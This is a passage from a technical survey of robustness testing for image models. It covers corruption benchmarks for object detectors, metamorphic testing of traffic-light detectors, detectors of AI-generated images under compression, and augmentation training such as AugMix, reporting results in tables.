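|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 62.9 | 3.8% | 29.4 points |
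| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 77.5 | 3.8% | 26.3 points |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 78.2 | 4.5% | 33.9 points |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 98.3 | 9.8% | 30.5 points |

Molmo2-8B failed severely in 6 of the 133 settings and InternVL3.5-4B in 13, but Molmo2-8B's largest drop was bigger than InternVL3.5-4B's. Qwen3-VL-30B made the fewest errors on average, but its score still fell 29 points in its worst setting.

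The largest drop depends on a single setting, so adding one bizarre corruption to the list can change every model's score. This version of MMBench has 869 questions, so differences of two or three points may also be due to chance.

Strong resampling did the most harm on MMBench. This matters only if a system enlarges small images before analysing them. A tester can make the worst case more informative by removing corruptions that cannot occur in the system's intended use, then checking the error rate for each one that remains.

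## How are object detectors and fake-image detectors tested with altered images?

An object detector can go wrong in more ways than a classifier. It can miss a pedestrian, report one where there is only a shadow, draw the box in the wrong place or mislabel the object. A car may hit a pedestrian its detector misses, or brake hard in fast traffic for one who isn't there. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an incident in which Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and slowed down at highway speed.

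Mean average precision (mAP) combines missed objects, which limit recall, and false boxes, which lower precision, into a single score. Two detectors can therefore have the same mAP even if one misses more objects and the other draws more false boxes. A tester who cares about the difference also needs to count misses and false boxes separately, at the confidence threshold the finished system will use.

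Many disturbances affect small objects most. A horizontal motion blur that averages 15 neighbouring pixels leaves a 200-pixel-wide car at full contrast except near its edges, but it turns an 8-pixel-wide traffic light into a 22-pixel-wide smear with at most about half its original contrast. The same placement error also lowers the intersection over union (IoU) more for small boxes. If a detector places a box 3 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 0.54 for a 10-pixel-wide box and 0.94 for a 100-pixel-wide box.

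Software can move the bounding boxes to match a geometric edit, but the tester must still make some decisions, such as whether the detector should report a car when a crop leaves only its rear bumper in the frame.

### Corruption benchmarks for object detection

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) used the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions to test object detectors. They adapted the code to images of any size, which produced the imagecorruptions package that imgaug's wrappers call. They then corrupted the test images of three datasets at all five severities to create Pascal-C and COCO-C, which contain everyday scenes, and Cityscapes-C, which contains street scenes.

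Their main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC). If $P_{c,s}$ is a detector's average precision under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that the detector keeps. Neither formula needs a reference model, so they avoid the uneven weights that AlexNet brings into the mean corruption error. These were the results for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with a ResNet-50 network processing the images:

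| Dataset | Clean score | Corrupted score (mPC) | Share kept (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

The Pascal score counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, while the COCO and Cityscapes scores average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so part of Pascal's advantage may come from more lenient scoring. The detector did about equally well on clean COCO and Cityscapes images but lost much more on altered Cityscapes images, which Michaelis and colleagues connect with the dataset's many small objects.

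They also compared improving a detector's backbone, the network that turns an image into features, with improving its head, which turns those features into boxes. A larger backbone raised Faster R-CNN's COCO score from 36.3 to 41.3 on clean images and by about as much on corrupted ones, from 18.2 to 23.4. Cascade Mask R-CNN, which has a more elaborate head on the original backbone, scored 41.2 on clean images but only 20.7 on corrupted ones, apparently because a better head can't recover information that the backbone has already lost.

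Fog that thickens with distance also greatly lowered Faster R-CNN's score on Foggy Cityscapes, from 36.4 in clear images to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at visibilities of roughly 600, 300 and 150 metres.

Newer detectors score higher, but corruption still lowers their scores a lot. In tests by Yang and colleagues, YOLOv8s, a small and fast detector released in 2023, fell from 46.1 on COCO to 25.5 on COCO-C. It kept 55% of its score, compared with 47% for their version of Faster R-CNN. The strongest detector in the 2019 study, Hybrid Task Cascade, had already reached 32.7 on COCO-C with a much heavier backbone, so a later release date doesn't guarantee robustness. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR similarly decline steadily as corruption becomes more severe.

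Some detectors fail almost completely on particular corruptions, which an average score can hide. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that the score of YOLO-World, which looks for whatever objects a user names in text, approaches zero on COCO-C under strong noise and strong pixelation. In *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025), Grounding DINO, another detector that takes text, scored 45.3 under fog but only 12.3 under pixelation and 7.6 under zoom blur, even after a standard method had adapted it to the corrupted images. In surveillance footage, *OD-VIRAT* (2025) found that the mAP of DETR, an early transformer-based detector, dropped below 10% under severity 5 Gaussian noise and motion blur.

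How much a corruption changes an image's pixels is a poor guide to how much it lowers a detector's score. In the 2019 study, Faster R-CNN tended to keep slightly more of its score under corruptions that changed the pixel values more, with a correlation of 0.45 across the fifteen types. Fog and brightness change nearly every pixel but leave local shapes intact, while impulse noise changes few pixels and lowers the score greatly.

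Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, therefore keep the two quantities apart. Their benchmark, COCO-Degradation, applies 59 operations from three sources to 5,000 COCO images at five severities each. For every operation $D$ and severity $l$, they report the average difference between the clean image $x^{(n)}$ and its altered copy:

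$$d_{D,l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d\big(x^{(n)},\, x^{(n)}_{D,l}\big).$$

Becker and colleagues calculate this with three standard measures $d$, covering pixel values, local structure and the features of a neural network. Two of their sources both supply a "Gaussian blur" with severities from 1 to 5, but the same severity number gives a different amount of blur in each. Readers can see this mismatch in the published $d$ values without running either program. They also record where each fault arises, because an unfocused lens, a moving camera and smoothing software can all produce blur, and a detector that copes with one kind may fail on another.

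### Metamorphic testing

Benchmarks with boxes drawn by people have a correct answer for every image, but a developer with thousands of hours of unlabelled driving video has no such answers to test against. Software engineers have long faced this problem with programs whose correct output isn't known in advance. One solution is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. For example, a steering model should give roughly the same angle after a program adds light rain to a photograph, even if the right angle is unknown.

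DeepTest (Tian et al., 2018) applied this idea to networks that set a car's steering angle. It made test images by simulating weather and applying affine transformations such as shifts and rotations. It chose among possible edits using neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that the test images have activated, on the theory that inactive units may be responsible for untested behaviour. DeepRoad, a related tool, produced its weather with a generative adversarial network instead.

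TigAug applies metamorphic testing to object detectors that find traffic lights and read their colour. Lu and colleagues use twelve alterations in three families: weather $\mathbb{W}$, camera effects $\mathbb{C}$ and changes to the traffic lights themselves $\mathbb{L}$. Let $m[i]$ be the output of detector $m$ on image $i$, let $\tau(i)$ be the altered image, and let $\mathcal{E}$ mean that two outputs agree. For weather and camera effects, the relation is

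$$\forall i\in\mathbb{I},\ \forall \tau\in\mathbb{W}\cup\mathbb{C}:\quad \mathcal{E}\{m[i],\ m[\tau(i)]\}.$$

Snow doesn't move a traffic light or change its colour, so the boxes and colours should stay the same. For changes to the lights, the output should change in step with the image:

$$\forall i\in\mathbb{I},\ \forall \tau\in\mathbb{L}:\quad \mathcal{E}\{\tau(m[i]),\ m[\tau(i)]\}.$$

If the program turns a red light green, the detector's answer for the new image should be its answer for the original image with red changed to green.

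A detector's outputs can agree without being correct. The detector satisfies the first relation if it misses the same light in both images, and violates it if it misses the light only in the clear one. Requiring exact agreement would also be too strict, because boxes shift by a pixel or two for harmless reasons. Lu and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring the outputs against labelled lights with mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Their experiment therefore depends on human labels, although the relations could work without them.

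These are the settings for the weather and camera effects:

| Alteration | Tool | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | imgaug | drop size 0.1 to 0.2, speed 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Snow | imgaug | severity 2 |
| Fog | imgaug | severity 2 |
| Lens flare | Adobe Photoshop | added flare layer |
| Overexposure | imgaug | severity 4 |
| Underexposure | imgaug | severity 1 |
| Motion blur | imgaug | kernel of 15 × 15 pixels |

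The paper doesn't name an imgaug function for the two exposure effects. The numbered brightness corruption in imgaug only makes images brighter, so another tester could not recreate the underexposed images from the paper's description alone.

The remaining five alterations edit the traffic lights. To change a light's colour, the program cuts it out, fills the hole, swaps red and green, flips the light so that red is still at the top or left, and blends it back in. Other edits move a light sideways by the width of its box, add copies, turn a vertical light horizontal or vice versa, and shrink the scene as if the camera were further away. The program updates the box and colour labels each time.

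### What TigAug found

Lu and colleagues trained four detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD) on each of two datasets, LISA (36,265 images from California after cleaning) and Bosch (10,300 images). On the altered test images, the eight trained models' mAP fell by 39.8% on average. YOLOv5's mAP fell from 0.615 to 0.422 on LISA, and Faster R-CNN's from 0.459 to 0.212.

The 39.8% is the average of eight relative falls, so it gives every model equal weight, including SSD on Bosch, which scored only 0.057 on unaltered images. Rotating the lights lowered mAP by 63.9%, motion blur by 63.5%, and shrinking the scene by only 17.1%. Unlike blur, rotation tests whether a detector recognises a type of traffic light that may be rare where its training images came from.

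The researchers then retrained the detectors, adding a fifth of the altered training images to the originals. On altered test images, the retrained models' mAP was on average 67.5% higher than the original models'. This is roughly a full recovery, because a score that has fallen by 39.8% must rise by about 66% to return to its original level. One YOLOv5 model, trained on all twelve alterations together, scored 0.608 on the altered LISA images, almost as high as the original model's 0.615 on unaltered ones.

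But the same program made the altered images for both retraining and testing, with the same settings, down to the 15-pixel blur kernel. The recovery is good evidence that detectors can learn these twelve alterations, but it doesn't show that they would cope with a longer blur or real rain. Training on eleven alterations and testing on the twelfth would have been more informative about unfamiliar conditions, where the benefits of such training are much less certain. Retraining changed the average scores on unaltered test images only slightly.

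Three graduate students also judged whether the altered LISA images looked natural, which took two person-months. On average, they rejected 27.9% of the images from each alteration. The share was below 10% for rain, exposure changes, motion blur and shrinking, and between 32% and 56% for the other seven alterations. They often rejected lens flare images because the program had added the flare to night scenes. In many of the rejected snow and fog images, people couldn't see the traffic lights either.

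Removing the unnatural images from the training data made little difference to the retrained YOLOv5 and YOLOX models, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the images need no manual cleaning. That is reasonable for training, but in testing, a light completely hidden by fog still counts as a miss if the detector doesn't report it. The original models lost less mAP without the unnatural test images, so the 39.8% figure overstates how badly they handle readable images.

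### When does an altered image still deserve its label?

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose using human performance to set the limit. If a change does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's. To apply this rule, they need a scale for the visible change between an original image $x$ and its altered copy $x'$. They base it on visual information fidelity (VIF), an automatic measure of image quality that is 1 when the copy is as good as the original:

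$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image,}\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

About 2,000 people took part in the experiments. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and said whether it contained a car. The researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet images for each of eight alterations, and five people judged every image. The researchers then looked for the value of $\Delta_v$ at which people's accuracy dropped significantly, and the value at which the consistency of their answers did.

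For frost, accuracy held up to $\Delta_v = 0.84$ and consistency up to $\Delta_v = 0.91$. A model must therefore be at least as accurate on frosted images with $\Delta_v \leq 0.84$ as on the originals, and for $\Delta_v \leq 0.91$ it must keep its original answers as reliably as it does under barely visible frost. The consistency requirement needs no labels, so it works like TigAug's weather relation with an upper limit on how severe the weather can be.

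By this standard, ImageNet-C's strongest brightness changes go beyond what people tolerated, while its strongest Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost do not reach the human limit. A low score on the brightest images may therefore be excusable, and a good score on the noisiest ones doesn't show that a model can handle as much noise as people can.

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a model could fail after only a small drop in accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 99.5% to 99.1% under tolerable noise. To pass, a model had to show with confidence that its accuracy had not fallen at all. Given the statistical spread measured for ResNet-50, that would have required 100.5% accuracy on the noisy images. The sizes of the drops are more useful than the pass-or-fail results. The accuracy of one classifier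 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated.

The limits also depend on the images and the task. For JPEG compression, people's accuracy held steady up to a limit of 0.94 on ImageNet but only 0.60 on CIFAR-10. A statistical threshold depends on the number of participants too, because a larger experiment would reveal smaller drops in accuracy and so lower the limit. Hu and colleagues left object detection to future work, and their limits can't simply be applied to it, because noticing a car somewhere in a photograph is much easier than reading a distant traffic light.

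Testing an object detector on altered images requires judging whether each labelled object is still visible. The same fog can leave a nearby light clear and hide one at the end of the street, so a single limit for the whole image would be too strict for one and too lenient for the other. Image-quality measures such as those Becker and colleagues use don't establish whether an object is visible, and they present theirs as descriptions of the distortion, not as predictors of how hard the task is. A more direct method is to show people the altered image and ask whether they can still make out each labelled object.

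Testers can then score the unreadable objects separately instead of deleting them. A fair test of the object detector excludes the hidden traffic light, but a safety test of the whole car has to include it because the car still has to stop for it.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

A fake-image detector is a classifier that decides whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator. The JPEG compression used to test it is the same kind that many online platforms apply, whereas rule-based fog only imitates real fog. Compression doesn't change whether a picture was generated, so the label stays correct. But it can destroy the faint pixel patterns that many of these detectors rely on and that people never notice.

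*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five detectors on images from 20 test sets. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of a detector's accuracy on real and on generated images, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results for four of them at three JPEG quality settings:

| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 30 |
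|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

CuRe is the paper's own method. GAPL is almost as accurate on lightly compressed images but loses nearly 17 points at quality 30. How much this drop matters depends on how heavily platforms compress images. In *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) collected 9,646 copies of 162 viral images from the web. Most of the JPEG copies had quality settings between about 70 and 95, so the quality 70 column is more relevant for a single round of compression.

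But viral images go through many rounds of alteration. Guillaro and colleagues simulated this by randomly cropping, resizing and compressing each image in up to five successive rounds, using file formats and quality settings in the proportions they had found online. Six detectors averaged 70.7% on a randomly chosen simulated copy and 63.4% on a randomly chosen copy that had actually circulated online. The two collections contain different pictures, so the gap does not measure the simulation's error alone. The online copies' history is also unknown, and they may have gone through more than five rounds.

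The simulated copies still helped improve detection on real ones. The researchers developed a method that combines a detector's scores for all available copies of an image, giving less weight to scores that are likely to be unreliable given the copy's estimated quality. With weights fitted on simulated copies, the method reached 70.3% on the real web images, compared with 63.0% for a plain average of the scores. Fitting the weights on the real copies raised this only to 71.4%.

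*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) describes a test that uses real alterations instead of simulated ones. It includes 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, each sent between two and six times through services such as WhatsApp, Facebook, X and Telegram. It also includes photographs of pictures displayed on screens. Sharing the images captures processing that the platforms don't disclose, but the collection can become outdated if a platform changes its settings.

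Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, report on a competition that used images from 42 generators and applied 36 types of alteration. The organisers altered half of the test images, applying one to five random alterations to each in sequence. Some alterations, such as attacks that erase watermarks, go beyond ordinary platform processing. The winning team, MICV, had an AUROC of 0.997 on unaltered images and 0.972 on altered ones, which means the chance that its detector would rate a random real image as more suspicious than a random fake rose from about 0.3% to 2.8%. For a team called Shallow Real, the same chance rose from 0.5% to 16.6%. This increase put the team ninth in the final ranking, although its score on unaltered images was the third best among the top nine.

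Unlike TigAug's evaluation, the competition used different sets of alterations for training, validation and testing, so that teams could not train on the test alterations. This only partly worked, because the third-placed team looked through the validation images and added to its training three kinds of distortion that seemed to match those images better.

A dataset's file formats can also spoil such a test. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examines a case in which heavy JPEG compression seemed to make a detector better at spotting fakes. The real images in the dataset were already JPEG files, so their compression history differed from that of the generated images. When the researchers saved every image at JPEG quality 95 before testing, the apparent improvement in AUROC halved, from 0.022 to 0.011. Nearly all of the remaining improvement came from one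 older generator, BigGAN, whose enlarged low-resolution images react unusually to compression.

The same problem may affect *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of posters, screenshots and other images full of text, whose fakes were made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. JPEG compression lowered the score of the best detector, NPR, more than the other alterations did. The benchmark's fakes are PNG files, which lose no detail, while some of its real images are JPEGs. NPR's high score on the original files may therefore come partly from recognising compression, which no longer helps tell real images from fakes once all of them are compressed.

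## Does training on augmented images make a model robust?

The most direct way to prepare a model for fog or noise is to add fog or noise to its training images. This usually works if the test applies the same disturbance. TigAug's retrained traffic-light detectors, for example, regained nearly all the accuracy they had lost on the program's edited images. But cameras also operate in conditions that nobody simulated, so developers need to know whether a gain on one disturbance carries over to others.

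### Training on one corruption

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch, each on one kind of distorted image. The networks chose among sixteen everyday classes, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each network did clearly better on the distortion it was trained on than people who saw the images for a fifth of a second.

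These gains rarely carried over to other distortions. Uniform noise adds a random number from a fixed range to each pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other. Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Networks trained on eight distortions, including one of the two noises, did well on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on the other noise, compared with above 70% for a network trained on it.

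Later results were more encouraging. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C's impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 42% to 68%. The 2018 results may have been worse because the test was harsher. Geirhos and colleagues added their uniform noise to greyscale images after cutting the contrast to 30%, so a network had to cope with several changes at once.

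### Fine detail and broad structure

Yin and colleagues also found that noise training made some results worse. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with tiny images, averaged over the five severities:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Fine detail filtered out | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
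| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 60.0% | 85.6% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |

Noise training raised the average accuracy over all fifteen corruptions from 77.3% to 82.9%. But the mean corruption error, with the ordinary network as the reference, improved only from 100 to 98, because the error on foggy images nearly tripled.

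Yin and colleagues propose an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies making up the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies making up edges and texture. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it damages fine detail most relative to the detail's own energy. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter the low frequencies. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on broad structure, which makes it more vulnerable to fog and low contrast.

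To measure how much a corruption $C$ affects the fine detail of an image $X$, the researchers used a filter $H$ that keeps only the fastest waves and calculated

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}.$$

In general, training with noise helped more on corruptions where a larger share of the change to the image was in the high frequencies, and it hurt on those where the share was small.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers added noise made only of the slowest waves, and the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. With fast-wave noise, the noise-trained network was far better. In the second, they filtered the fine detail out of every image before it reached a network. This network had no noise training, but it also improved on noise and blur and got worse in fog and at low contrast, as the table shows. This result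 is good evidence that the reliance on broad structure causes the trade-off.

Frequency alone doesn't explain how training affects robustness to fog, which is an important exception. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same energy as fog at every frequency, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than broad structure, because photographs carry so much of their information in low frequencies. Fog also reduces the contrast of the picture itself, whereas the noise is unrelated to the picture.

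AutoAugment, the last column of the table, applies a varied mixture of image operations that an automated search selected to raise accuracy on clean images. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests both. Even without them, it had the best average, 86.1%, and did worse than ordinary training on only one of the fifteen corruptions, pixelation. Training on varied augmentations therefore seems to avoid much of the trade-off.

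### AugMix

Applying many random operations one after another produces varied images, but it can also quickly ruin them. *AugMix* (2019) limits the damage by averaging several altered copies. In its standard form, it treats each training image $x$ as follows:

1. The program makes three copies and applies a different chain of one to three random operations to each. The operations include rotating, shearing, shifting and solarizing.
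2. It draws three random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely, and averages the copies $x_1, x_2, x_3$ using these weights.
3. It draws a random number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blends the average with the original image:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,x_i.$$

4. It repeats the first three steps to make a second mixed image.
5. The network classifies the original and both mixed images, and the training program penalises wrong answers on the original and disagreement among the three.

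Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the three chains change it to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.46. With $m = 0.4$, the final value is 0.476, much closer to the original than any single chain's result.

The penalty for disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the class probabilities for the three images and $M$ is their average, the full loss is

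$$L(p,y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss for the label $y$, $\lambda$ weights the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the network gives "car" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both mixed images, with "truck" the only alternative, the divergence is about 0.05. It is zero when all three predictions match. The penalty triples the number of images the network must process.

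AugMix was a large improvement when it was introduced. When Mintun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with it, the average error on ImageNet-C fell from 58.1% to 49.2%. Models trained on huge sets of web images have since reached far lower error, so AugMix now matters more as a part of other training methods than for its own score.

### Augmentation helps most on corruptions that resemble it

Mintun and colleagues found that leaving a benchmark's own corruptions out of training isn't enough to keep the test fair. They trained several networks on images made by overlaying altered copies of a picture, with a different alteration for each network, and tested them all on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Shifting, shearing or rotating the copies still lowered the error considerably, because overlaid shifted copies look blurred. Colour operations gave no gain.

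To study this more generally, they needed a distance between a training method and a corruption. They built it on the measure they also used to compare corruptions, an operation $t$'s average effect on a classifier's hidden-layer values $\hat f$:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

A training method produces many different alterations. The minimal sample distance takes a large random sample $A$ of them and finds the one closest to the corruption's average effect:

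$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a\in A}\ \big\|\,f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|.$$

The researchers used the closest alteration instead of the average one because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error on a corruption low. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. A varied augmentation method can therefore be close to many corruptions, even if its average alteration resembles none of them.

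They then trained networks with all 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance generally meant fewer errors (rank correlation above 0.6), but for brightness the distance was a poor predictor of error. Adding sideways shifts brought a method closer to motion blur and lowered the error there, and adding solarizing did the same for impulse noise.

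This raises the question of how well these methods handle corruptions that resemble nothing in their training. Mintun and colleagues used their ten deliberately unfamiliar corruptions, such as sparkles and sine waves, to find out. They call the set ImageNet-C-bar, after the bar they write over the C. These are the average errors of ResNet-50 networks:

| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
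|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, Stylized-ImageNet repaints them in the style of other pictures, and DeepAugment distorts them with an image-to-image network. Every method gained less on the unfamiliar corruptions than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept about 60% of its gain on the unfamiliar corruptions, while Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth.

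The new corruptions are not simply harder, because four networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation, including a vision transformer, did about as well or better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. A fifth did slightly worse.

The gains were also uneven within the new set. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only 2.4 on inverse sparkles. Every method greatly improved results on "blue noise sample", which scatters dark pixels over the image. This corruption looks similar to impulse noise but is far from it by the researchers' measure, so the measure may not capture a real resemblance. With this corruption and the checkerboard pattern excluded, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian perform about the same as ordinary training.

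A nine-point gain on ImageNet-C can therefore mean quite different things, depending on what the model trained on. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out some corruption types for a final test, as is done with data, and choosing ones unlike those used during development. They also found that training on one simple operation can help with many complicated corruptions that resemble it, and that adding dissimilar operations does little harm. A broad mixture is therefore a sensible choice when developers don't know which corruptions to expect.

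### Newer recipes

Recent methods use other neural networks to add variety. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) replaced about half of the training photographs with images from a diffusion model. They then changed some images of both kinds to match the styles of 1,000 paintings. Finally, they applied TrivialAugment, which picks image operations at random.

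The repainting uses one network to turn the picture $c$ and the painting $s$ into grids of features. It gives each of the picture's feature channels the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same channel in the painting:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s).$$

A second network turns the result back into an image. The shapes mostly survive, while the colours and textures change. Siedel and colleagues expected this method to suit generated images, which tend to have good shapes but slightly unnatural textures.

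They tested the ingredients separately on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two datasets of small images:

| Training images | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 48.8% | 62.0% | 24.6% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9% | 65.9% | 68.0% | 39.4% |
| TrivialAugment and painting styles | 82.1% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 44.4% |
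| TrivialAugment and generated pictures | 82.3% | 67.1% | 73.7% | 45.6% |
| All three | 82.4% | 71.6% | 73.1% | 48.0% |

TrivialAugment alone provides most of the improvement on corrupted images. Generated images help much more on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, but the model that generated them was trained on the full ImageNet dataset, so part of the gain on Tiny ImageNet probably comes from extra data.

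With longer training and a few additions, the recipe reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C. NoisyMix, the previous leader, reached 92.8% after equally long training. Repainting makes each pass through the training images take 2.6 to 2.7 times as long as in ordinary training.

The generated pictures didn't need to look natural to improve robustness. On CIFAR-100, robustness was highest when the researchers repainted half of them, although this made the set less similar to the real photographs (the Fréchet inception distance rose from 3.3 to 13.1).

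Siedel and colleagues also tested the recipe on unfamiliar corruptions selected by Mintun's method. It beat ordinary training by 23 points on CIFAR-100's standard corruptions and 15 on the unfamiliar ones, and by 25 and 14 points on Tiny ImageNet. Newer recipes still improve more on the standard corruptions, but they keep more than half of that gain on unfamiliar ones.

### Results in real weather

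Real fog and snow are a harder test, since no image library produced them. Shapiro and colleagues measured how well a segmentation network called REIN labels the pixels of ACDC photographs. They began with a network trained on clear images and continued its training in three ways. One added hand-written weather effects, which they built with Albumentations and Kornia. Another combined these effects with generated weather. The last used real photographs of bad weather and darkness. These are the mIoU scores:

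| Test images | Clear images only | With simple effects | With simple and generated effects | With real adverse images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 83.5 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| Rain | 78.7 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 82.4 |
| Night | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.5 | 62.1 |
| Snow | 77.0 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Clear | 78.6 | 78.2 | 81.7 | 78.8 |

At night, training with simple effects gave about two thirds of the benefit of training with real images, but it gave only about 15% in snow and none in fog. Adding generated weather made no real difference in bad conditions, though it raised the score in clear weather by 3.5 points over simple effects alone. The real photographs also show additional streets and vehicles, so some of their lead may not come from the weather.

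Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, trained object detectors on clear photographs from BDD100K. For a second version of each detector, they replaced half of the photographs with images to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog, snow or darkness. They checked the edited images by hand and discarded those with missing objects or extreme changes, including 30% of the foggy ones. The detectors then faced 250 real ACDC photographs of each condition and 250 clear ones from BDD100K. These are the mAP scores for two of the detectors:

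| Test images | Faster R-CNN, clear training | Faster R-CNN, half generated | YOLOv10 medium, clear training | YOLOv10 medium, half generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 42.9 | 44.9 | 25.5 | 25.6 |
| Rain | 34.8 | 37.5 | 19.2 | 18.2 |
| Night | 34.5 | 41.3 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Snow | 41.3 | 43.5 | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| Clear | 63.5 | 72.8 | 37.5 | 37.2 |

Faster R-CNN improved in every condition, while YOLOv10 mostly got slightly worse. A smaller version of YOLOv10 also lost accuracy in every condition except rain. Faster R-CNN gained most in clear weather, even though it trained on half as many clear photographs. The generated images may have helped it by adding variety, or the version trained on clear images may have happened to be unusually poor. The study estimates uncertainty by resampling the test images, which doesn't account for differences between training runs.

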